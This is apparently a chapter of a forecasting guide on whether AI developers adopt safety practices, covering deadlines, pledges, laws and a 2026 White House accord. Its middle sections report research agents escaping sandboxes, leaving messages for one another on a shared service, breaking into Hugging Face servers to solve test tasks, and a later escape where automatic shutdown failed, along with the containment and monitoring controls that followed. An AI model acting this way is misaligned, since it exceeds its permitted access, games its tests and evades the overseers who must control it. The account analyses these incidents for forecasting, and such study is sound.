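The power to delay a release is the strongest sign, especially if someone has used it, because using it means giving up something the company's leaders want. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). The announcement shows that the company can stop a release, but a forecaster would also want to know whether the head of safety could have stopped it over the other executives' objections. The same question applies to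 the six companies that promised to hire auditors, since an auditor's findings are more likely to change a release if a named executive can delay it in response.

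## Judging whether a deadline will force a decision

Executives who support a safety practice can still put off deciding on it, because other work usually seems more urgent. A deadline pushes them to decide if missing it would hurt the company. Many dates in AI policy can be missed without such harm, so a forecaster has to find out what would happen to the company the day after the deadline.

### Four kinds of deadline

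A deadline can come from a law with penalties, from a release that can't go ahead without the practice, from a pledge due at a public event, or from the company's own calendar. For each one, it helps to ask who set the date, what the company would lose by missing it, and who would notice.

| Kind of deadline | Who sets it | Cost of missing it | Who would notice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law with penalties | Legislators | A fine or a lawsuit | A regulator, if companies have to report to it | California's SB 53 |
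| Condition for a release | Whoever can block the release | Lost sales until the practice is in place | The staff who approve releases | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Pledge due at a public event | The organizers and the companies | Embarrassment | Journalists, campaigners and other governments | The Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks |
| The company's own date | The company | Usually nothing | Often only its staff | xAI's date for finishing its framework |

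A condition for a release falls due whenever the company wants to ship, so it has no fixed date. Commercial interest pushes the company to decide, but also to do the practice quickly or waive the condition. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but in 2024 it reportedly squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into a week. The forecaster should find out who can waive the condition. If the executive who wants the release can, the condition is not much stronger than a deadline the company sets itself.

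The US government has no such power over releases. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that asks companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the order allows 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* adds that the order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement, so a developer can release a model without any review.

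### Deadlines for fixing exploited software flaws

The best measurements of the effect of deadlines come from computer security. Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a public catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. Each entry sets a deadline for federal agencies to fix the flaw. Other organizations can read the catalog but don't have to meet the deadline.

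*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) measured how fast organizations make these repairs. It used scans of more than a million organizations by Bitsight, a company that checks the internet for security weaknesses. The scans could detect about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog. The median time to repair was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others. Even so, organizations repaired only about 40% of listed flaws by the deadline, which was three weeks for most recent entries.

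Flaws on CISA's list were repaired 3.5 times faster, but this is not a clean test of deadlines. CISA lists only flaws that attackers are already using, which is a reason to fix them even without a deadline. It also lists only flaws that have a fix available. Listed flaws tend to be more severe, too. Nearly 60% of those in the sample were rated "critical", the top rating, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones.

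The difference between cataloged and uncataloged flaws is smaller when the flaws compared are equally severe. Organizations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times faster if they were in the catalog and high-severity flaws 1.8 times faster, but there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. If the listing and its deadline had a strong effect of their own, organizations should have fixed the listed medium-severity flaws faster too.

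Many repairs also happen without a deadline. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code, that entered CISA's catalog almost four months after a fix came out. A security company's manager said that more than 40% of GitLab installations still lacked the fix. The rest, possibly more than half, had it before CISA set a deadline.

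A better test compares organizations that face the same flaws when the deadline binds only some of them. Edwards found that federal agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time than other organizations did. The difference was about 15 percentage points, which implies averages of roughly 39% for the agencies and 24% for the others. (Both are below the overall 40% because that figure gives more weight to common flaws, which organizations fix on time somewhat more often.) For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, the rates were 53.6% for the agencies and 34.2% for the others.

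Going by both pairs of numbers, a binding deadline about doubles the odds of acting on time. A forecaster could apply that to AI as a rough adjustment, raising a 50% estimate to 67% when a law sets the date. But agencies differ from companies in other ways, and some of the gap may come from CISA's regular scans of agency systems, which make a missed repair easy to notice. Even when the date was compulsory and the fix already existed, agencies missed the one-week deadline for critical flaws almost half the time.

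The data also suggest that organizations that miss a deadline tend to miss it by a lot. If 40% of repairs are done by the deadline and 50% by day 174, only about one in six of the repairs outstanding at the deadline is done in the months between. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from somewhat different calculations, but it is some evidence against expecting a company that misses a date to act a few weeks later.

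CISA replaced its deadlines on June 10, 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, agencies now have between 3 and 60 days to fix most flaws. The deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control. The least urgent flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. CISA said it made the change partly because AI increases the number of flaws that people find and lets attackers exploit them sooner.

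Edwards's repair rates predate this change, so they don't show how well agencies meet the new deadlines. The shortest deadline is now three days, down from a week, and agencies may miss it more often even if they fix flaws faster. A forecaster who saw only the share of flaws fixed on time could then mistake an improvement for a decline. The same can happen with AI companies if a government shortens their deadlines.

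### The Seoul pledge

The AI industry's clearest test of a public deadline is the pledge sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

Four of the original sixteen (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver) had a framework by the end of 2024. Six more published one in February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, the Emirati company G42, and xAI, whose document was a draft. Ten of the sixteen therefore had a framework or a draft of one by the end of that month, when the pledge fell due. The deadline almost certainly affected the timing, since six companies would be unlikely to publish in the same month by chance.

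It is less clear whether the date made any company publish that would otherwise never have done so. Meta and Microsoft, for example, might have published a few months later without a summit. But as with the software flaws, most companies that missed the date did not publish soon after. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025, ten months after Paris. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the pledge after the original signatories. Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI signed in Seoul but are not among the twelve.

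Twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) had published, but the rate differed greatly between groups. All seven American companies that appear on most lists of frontier developers had published: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Only five of the other 13 signatories had (38%). For a similar pledge, a forecaster should start with an estimate well above 60% for OpenAI or Google and well below it for a smaller developer, although seven companies is a small sample.

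The three questions help explain the result. Governments and companies had set the date together, and companies that missed it risked only embarrassment. But anyone could check whether a document was on a company's website. Journalists and campaigners were certain to look at the best-known companies during the summit, while few people would have checked on Samsung. A public event probably works best as a deadline for companies that the public already watches and for practices that outsiders can check.

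### Laws in California and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The seven best-known American developers had already published frameworks when SB 53 took effect, so their compliance with its publication requirement is weak evidence that the law forced anything. The law matters more for what comes afterward, because a company that withdraws its framework or ignores it now risks a penalty. That risk is limited, since the maximum penalty for one violation is about the yearly cost of one employee in the earlier example of a classifier team.

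The law also lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify what they say. More than a year after the law passed, the paper says California still has to choose how detailed a framework must be, which companies such laws should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure that a covered company will have a framework, but not that it will contain a given practice. SB 53 has also inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so a developer that dislikes California's rules has less to gain by avoiding the state.

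The EU AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. A code of practice explains how companies can meet them. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it meets the duties in some other way. More than twenty companies had signed by the time the duties began, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

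Mistral AI's signature is informative because the company accepted a code backed by law after failing to publish the framework it had pledged at Seoul, where breaking the pledge carried no penalty. However, Mistral sells mainly in Europe, so it may have had more reason than most to stay on good terms with the regulator.

The code sets a higher minimum than California's SB 53. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, while the code requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

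The possible fines are also much larger, at up to 3% of global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But the European Commission could not impose these fines until August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. A forecaster should look for the date when someone can first punish a company, which is often later than the date the law takes effect. Companies' behavior in the first year shows how they respond to a legal duty without a penalty, and too little time has passed since then to learn how they respond to the fines.

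### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026 calls for four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as internal controls on a model's abilities and behavior, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor who does the same, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The controls are also meant to keep models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

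For two months, none of this had a date. On December 3, the companies met the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on a schedule. According to Stan, the White House published the schedule that evening.

| Date | Commitment | What the schedule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
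| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit has to finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls have to be working |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the standards are |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a problem |

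The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that by the end of December the companies must produce roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, and publish a process for controls that stop models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" these controls should cover.

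These dates come closest to a pledge due at a public event, although the event has already taken place. The companies and the task force set the dates together, which makes them easier to meet, because a company is unlikely to accept a four-week deadline for something it has not started. If all six hire an auditor by December 31, they may have moved faster because of the deadline, or they may have chosen auditors before the meeting and agreed to a date they knew they could keep. In either case, a forecaster can treat the short deadline as a sign that the companies will hire auditors, but their meeting it would be weak evidence that deadlines work.

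A developer that misses a date faces no legal penalty, because the schedule sets none and the task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Missing a date could still hurt a developer politically. The task force told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The federal government is also a regulator and a large customer, so a company may not want to be the only one of the six to miss a date. If two or three of them miss it together, that pressure mostly disappears.

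Outsiders can spot a missed deadline more easily for some commitments than for others. A company can name its auditor in a press release, and reporters will probably ask about it in January. A board committee's meeting is private, and so are internal standards unless the company publishes them. Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, instead of a separate channel for each. This is convenient for both sides but may make it harder for outsiders to tell which company is late.

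The task force may also lose interest. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) dates from mid-October, so that period should end in February 2027, soon after the last deadline in the schedule. A forecaster with a question about the rest of 2027 should check whether anyone in government is still responsible for following up.

The January commitments are less certain than the hiring of auditors because they are harder to see. The commitment to hold a board meeting is weaker still because of the word "aim": a company that tried and failed to schedule one could argue that it had kept its promise.

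### Meeting the form without the substance

A deadline forces a company to produce whatever its wording covers. If the wording covers only part of a practice, the company can deliver that part on time and leave out the rest.

xAI's draft framework is an example. It appeared in time for the Paris summit, but applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. Three of the twelve companies in METR's count (Naver, Cohere and Nvidia) published policies without capability thresholds, though the Seoul pledge had called for thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. All four companies could say that they had published a framework.

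The order of dates in the White House schedule also makes it easy for a company to meet all five commitments without anyone having tested a single control. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum internal standards are due, so an auditor who starts work on January 1 may have no standards to audit against. The board committees are due to review compliance by January 31, the same day as the standards, so a committee that meets on January 20 could review compliance with rules that don't exist yet. The companies may already have standards, though, and an auditor can spend the first month learning how a company works.

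A forecaster can spot this in advance by writing down the easiest action that would meet the deadline as worded, then checking whether it would also satisfy the resolution criteria. For the auditor, that action is signing a contract. The deadline should therefore raise the estimate a lot if the question is whether the company has hired an auditor, but only a little if the question requires a finished audit, because the deadline covers only the first step.

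### Moving the date

When a company can't meet even the formal requirements by a deadline, the company or the government often changes the date. xAI promised to finish its framework within three months of the draft, by May 2025, but published the final version in August. No law required the original date and xAI faced no penalty for missing it, which is typical of dates that companies set themselves. The companies with climate targets had also set their own dates, and almost a third of them never disclosed the outcome.

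Governments move their dates as well. The AI Act required the EU's code of practice to be ready by May 2, 2025, but the code came out on July 10. The companies' August 2 date didn't change, so they had about three weeks to read the final text and decide whether to sign. In May 2026, Trump postponed an order on early access, and the US government issued a similar one in June.

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) shows how one delay can cause others. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a review of state AI laws and refer the "onerous" ones to the Justice Department. The Federal Communications Commission was then supposed to consider a national reporting standard for AI, but its 90 days begin only once those laws are identified, so the Commerce Department's delay also postpones the commission's deadline. The same administration set the dates in the White House accord, and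 a government that misses its own deadlines is probably less likely to press companies to meet theirs.

A deadline is more likely to move if it depends on an earlier step, if the people who have to meet it can also change it, or if several companies are behind at once. The deadline for technical controls under the White House accord could move for all three reasons. The controls depend on roadmaps that the companies write themselves, and if most of the six companies are late, the simplest solution is to set a new timeline.

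Resolution criteria should therefore name the original date and state that an extension doesn't count. A second forecast for a later date is also useful. Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 60% chance of adopting a practice by the deadline. If one in six companies that miss the deadline adopts the practice within the next six months, as the data on software flaws roughly suggest, the chance of adoption by then is 60% plus a sixth of the remaining 40%, or about 67%. Many people would guess 80% or 90%, because they assume a missed deadline means a short delay.

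The starting probability may already include the effect of a deadline. The climate targets all had end dates, so a forecaster who starts from their 61% should not raise it just because a new pledge also has one. Most of the 2023 White House commitments had no end date, so a forecaster should give a dated, easily checked pledge by a prominent company somewhat more than their 52%. A forecaster should double the odds only when a law sets the date, someone can already impose the penalty, and the law requires the practice being forecast rather than a document about it.

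## Judging what the developer loses by waiting or by acting first

Most safety practices have no binding deadline, so a company can adopt them now, later or never. Its choice depends largely on what its leaders expect to lose in each case. By listing these losses, a forecaster can see which facts would change the decision, even if the amounts are guesses.

### Comparing the expected costs

A company that waits may have an incident that the practice would have prevented. It may then have to stop work to investigate, and may face lawsuits, lost customers, resignations and stricter laws. A company that acts first uses staff time and computing power, often delays a release, and may fall behind rivals that did not slow down. These losses are mostly certain and come soon, whereas the losses from waiting may never happen.

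The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is deciding whether to monitor all its internal tests now or wait six months. Its leaders think the chance of a serious incident in that time is 10% without monitoring and 2% with it, so waiting adds 8 percentage points of risk.

| Result of an incident | Cost if it happens | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped work | $500 million | $40 million |
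| Lost customers | $250 million | $20 million |
| Lawsuits | $150 million | $12 million |
| Departing staff | $50 million | $4 million |
| Stricter law | $50 million | $4 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $80 million |

Acting now would cost $120 million: $40 million for computing power, $10 million for staff time, $20 million for a two-week delay to a release, and $50 million for the expected loss of business to rivals. The company would therefore wait. If it planned to adopt the monitoring later anyway, waiting would only postpone the $30 million for staff time and delay, so the extra cost of acting now would fall to $90 million. The company would still wait, but the decision would be close.

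Small changes reverse the decision. If the leaders raise their estimate of the chance of an incident to 20%, and still expect monitoring to prevent four-fifths of incidents, the expected cost of waiting doubles to $160 million. If rivals adopt the same monitoring simultaneously, the developer avoids the $50 million in lost business and acting costs only $70 million.

The example leaves out harm to other people. If an incident would also cost outsiders $1 billion, the total expected cost of waiting is $160 million, but the company pays only half of it. Lawsuits and fines can increase its share. The forecaster has to estimate what the company's leaders believe they will pay, which may be far from the true cost.

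### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how an incident can change these estimates. That spring, the company was training research models it never meant to release. The models' agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on May 12 an agent left a note on that service for other agents, and on May 26 another agent used the service to reach the internet.

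An internal team noticed this kind of behavior in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant it was. On July 4 the agents' activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI blocked one route, removed exposed passwords and keys, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By July 8 the agents were back online and had a new message board.

The main test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to find a hidden answer. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents looking for a way to pass began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on July 21. Xinhua's *California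 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI's response disrupted its own research. The company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, as it disclosed in August. It also required stronger sandboxes, and network controls designed to keep one compromised service from opening a path to the internet. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI said that many research workloads would stay paused until they met the new standard.

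OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% overhead, and a spokesperson said the company would not pass that cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI was short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had strained its capacity. If monitoring and customers compete for the same chips, the overhead also reduces the company's sales. The freeze also suggests that the break-in had not driven away many individual subscribers, although business customers may have reacted differently.

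### The second pause and the November controls

On September 20, an OpenAI agent escaped and reached an outside chatbot, the first escape the company had reported since announcing its August measures (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The automatic shutdown failed, so a person had to stop the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

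OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1, and stopped running them with tools. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. In the same month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished product, and gave up the sales it would have made.

The September escape did far less harm than the break-in, yet it led to a pause. In early July, unauthorized internet access had led only to repairs and a restart. The responses differed partly because by September OpenAI understood what such access could lead to. Another public failure would also have harmed the company more, since the Senate and California's attorney general were both investigating it by the end of September. A forecaster should therefore expect a company to react more strongly to a second incident than to a first one of the same size.

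In November OpenAI published the controls it then had in place. Most of them correspond closely to something that had gone wrong, as the details reported by 日本時事新聞 show:

| Failure | Later control |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared service | Training runs offline, behind three layers of isolation |
| Monitoring did not cover the tests that led to the break-in | Monitoring covers all use of frontier models in research |
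| An agent got through a gap in the network settings | Blocks at two independent layers |
| The automatic shutdown failed | A central system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order |

The central system works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break through the isolation, which could reveal weaknesses that no incident has exposed. Still, the table suggests that an incident is better evidence that a developer will adopt practices that would have stopped it than that the developer will adopt safety practices in general. The break-in made OpenAI more likely to adopt a monitoring system, but not much more likely to adopt, say, better protection against biological misuse.

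### The lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about its safety practices, and that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

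The possible penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. The order may matter most to a forecaster because it could require OpenAI to keep a practice that it can now drop.

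The two pauses ended before Bonta filed the lawsuit, so it can't have caused them. Expecting to be sued could have contributed to the pauses, but the new controls did not prevent the lawsuit. A company that expects to be sued over a past incident whatever it does has less to gain from acting quickly, although better safeguards still reduce the risk of another incident.

### What OpenAI could have adopted earlier

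OpenAI already had several of the safeguards it extended after July. It was monitoring its models' written reasoning in many frontier training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but it had not turned this monitoring on for the tests that led to the break-in. The company estimates that the system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

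The test environment also lacked the protections that surround models in OpenAI's products. When the company later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The reason to leave some protections out was that the tests were meant to find out what the models could do without them. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a developer can monitor a model without restraining it.

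Tighter isolation was probably also available. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxes' access to the package service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI had also received warnings, some from its own employees.

The main obstacle was that OpenAI had underestimated the risk of internal tests and had applied its existing monitoring where it thought the risk was highest. A practice that a company already uses in one part of its work is a good candidate for rapid expansion after an incident. Before an incident, though, partial use may suggest that the company's leaders think they have done enough.

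### The incident or the new evidence about Astra

OpenAI said it took its August measures because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Astra was not involved in the break-in. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent.

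The scope and timing of each measure help show whether the break-in or the evidence about Astra prompted it. OpenAI stopped models from running in its research clusters immediately after the break-in, well before it concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. It also required monitoring for models no more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in use. The evidence about Astra can't easily explain either measure, but it does explain the extra rule OpenAI introduced after August 7, which requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, even outside training and tests.

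The cause of the two-week pause is less clear. Kahn dates it to late July, which suggests that the break-in prompted it, but OpenAI may already have had worrying results from Astra. Fortune says the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pause at the Critical threshold, but in the framework itself OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", which a company could try to provide without pausing. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have decided that the evidence about Astra was too preliminary to justify losing two weeks of training.

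The September pause is the clearest case, because it began on the day of the escape and ended after OpenAI had fixed the cause. Incidents probably explain most of the broad monitoring and the second pause, and the evidence about Astra explains the strictest rules for that model. The two causes are related, since an agent needs considerable hacking skill to cause such an incident.

If a practice would clearly have stopped a company's own recent, public incident, a forecaster could reasonably triple the odds that the company adopts it, which raises a 30% estimate to about 56%. Tripling is a judgment based largely on one company, and the increase should be smaller if the incident stays private. OpenAI's July 4 outage was also an incident, but it led to repairs and no pause.

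### Developers that had no such incident

The natural comparison is with developers whose agents did not break into anything, but there are fewer of them than expected. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. TechSpot reports that three organizations were affected. Meta reported similar incidents. If these companies now tighten their tests, they may be reacting to their own experience.

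Google and xAI are better comparisons, because neither had disclosed an incident of this kind by the September accord. Both changed their public positions. Google was in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI about an industry body that would test models before release, and xAI's Elon Musk proposed that developers test each other's models. But Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, notes that a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had prompted the talks, which were under way before the public alarm in September. The break-in may therefore have had little to do with the talks.

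Neither Google nor xAI is publicly known to have paused training as OpenAI did. They may have tightened their internal monitoring without announcing it. Based on public evidence, OpenAI's incident changed other developers' proposals more than their practices.

### Three reasons why organizations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three explanations for why organizations in the same field become more alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient: compulsion, imitation and shared professional norms. Each explanation predicts a different pattern among AI developers.

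| Reason | Which developers change | When | What they adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | All those that depend on the same authority | Around the date it sets | Whatever it asks for |
| Imitation | Those unsure what works | After a developer they regard as successful | What they can see from outside |
| Professional norms | Those whose staff belong to the same networks | Gradually, often before any rule | What specialists consider good practice |

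Compulsion includes both the law and pressure from any organization a company depends on. OpenAI responded to legal compulsion when it wrote its governance framework to match California and EU requirements. The September accord is closer to informal compulsion. Google, Nvidia and xAI promised the same controls as the three signatories that had disclosed incidents, at the same time and after pressure from the same government. This is the best evidence that developers without an incident changed, and it suggests compulsion more than imitation.

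Imitation is most likely when nobody knows which methods work, which describes AI safety well. Anthropic discovered its own breaches after OpenAI's disclosure, which is consistent with imitation. But any careful developer that learned such breaches were possible would have reason to check its records, whether or not it admired OpenAI, and checking old tests takes little effort. Strong imitation would lead other developers to copy a practice that takes more resources, such as monitoring with a 20% overhead, within a few months, and a forecaster could look for that in 2027.

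Professional norms spread through people who share training, read the same research and move between companies. The word "pacing" began with a safety researcher at OpenAI and had spread this way to Anthropic by September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used it in an essay. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is trying to build such norms. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute doesn't want to impose requirements and will help the industry develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. Norms should have the most effect on practices that technical staff can introduce themselves, and much less on pauses, which executives control.

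Developers can also adopt similar practices without influencing each other. If several build agents with similar hacking skills and test them in similar ways, they will have similar incidents and need similar fixes. Before counting one developer's adoption as a reason to expect another's, a forecaster should check whether both were responding to the same problem.

One rival's adoption therefore justifies only a small increase in the estimate for a developer with no incident of its own. Multiplying the odds by 1.3 would raise a 30% estimate to about 36%. A new law or strong government pressure on the whole industry would justify a larger increase, but a forecaster who has already raised the estimate for a legal deadline should not count the deadline again.

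### Acting alone and shared thresholds

Developers often argue that a company that holds back alone falls behind without making the world much safer, because less careful rivals continue. Employees of several leading AI companies wrote in July of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Some company policies already take less careful rivals into account. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

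On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that all frontier developers would share. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles. One is that AI's capabilities relative to people's should be limited, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The other is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

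OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The company calls this score its "closest approximation of model IQ". A shared number would make it easier to compare developers, but perplexity measures general ability, not danger. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well people can monitor them.

The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh for an opening proposal, but the proposal as written would not stop any particular training run. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that even outside evaluators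 can't change companies' behavior without other measures, such as a requirement to fix the problems they find.

An agreement between companies can also expose them to lawsuits. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in an essay on September 12, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, paying subscribers to four AI services had sued the companies, claiming that the agreement broke antitrust law. Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled such talks. A shared limit is therefore more likely if a government takes part, although the courts have yet to decide whether the September statements were illegal.

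The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they complain that the joint approach is a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility. This is similar to the common objection that the competitive argument excuses inaction. If every developer waits for the others, all of them can say they are willing to act while none does. The argument also justifies less than developers sometimes imply, since it may justify continuing to train models but hardly justifies leaving existing monitors switched off.

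A developer can pause alone for a week or two despite competition, at least after an incident. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, and Altman and Brockman wrote that the second pause came "at a real competitive cost".

A company's promise to act if its rivals do is more credible when it says which threshold it would accept, how others could verify compliance and what it will do in the meantime. Supporting a binding law also adds credibility, because the law would apply to the company too. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the House of Representatives that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

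When a company makes such a promise, the forecaster can estimate how likely it is to adopt the limit with an agreement and without one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the major developers have a 20% chance of agreeing on a limit by a certain date. If they agree, the company has a 70% chance of following the limit in time. If they don't, it has a 10% chance of adopting the same limit alone. The total chance of adoption is 14% plus 8%, or 22%. Someone who considered only the company's promise might have said 70%.

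## Combining the evidence into a probability

A forecaster has to combine evidence about a company's record, the cost of a practice, its sponsors, its deadline and the consequences of delay into one probability. Adding percentage points works badly because the total can exceed 100%. For example, four encouraging facts worth 15 points each would raise an estimate from 52% to 112%. Multiplying odds avoids this problem because odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 100%.

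### The odds method

1. Write the resolution criteria and choose a base rate that fits them.
2. Convert the base rate to odds by dividing it by one minus itself. For 52%, this is 0.52 / 0.48, or 1.08.
3. Choose a ratio for each further piece of evidence and multiply the odds by it.
4. Convert the result back to a probability by dividing the odds by the odds plus one.

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The ratio is how common the evidence is among companies that later adopt the practice, divided by how common it is among those that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of kept promises had a public deadline that was close, but only 20% of broken ones did. The ratio for such a deadline is then 60/20, or 3, which raises the estimate. A ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower it.

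By the same numbers, the ratio for promises without a near deadline is 0.5, because they make up 40% of the kept promises and 80% of the broken ones. A forecaster who raises the estimate when a factor is present but doesn't lower it when the factor is absent will make forecasts that are too high on average.

Published studies often report an odds ratio instead, which is the odds of success with a factor divided by the odds without it. In the example, the odds ratio is 6 (3 divided by 0.5). Multiplying a base rate by 6 would be a mistake, because the base rate already includes some promises with deadlines.

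A ratio also changes the probability less when the estimate is already high. Doubling the odds raises 90% only to 95%, for example.

### Evidence that overlaps

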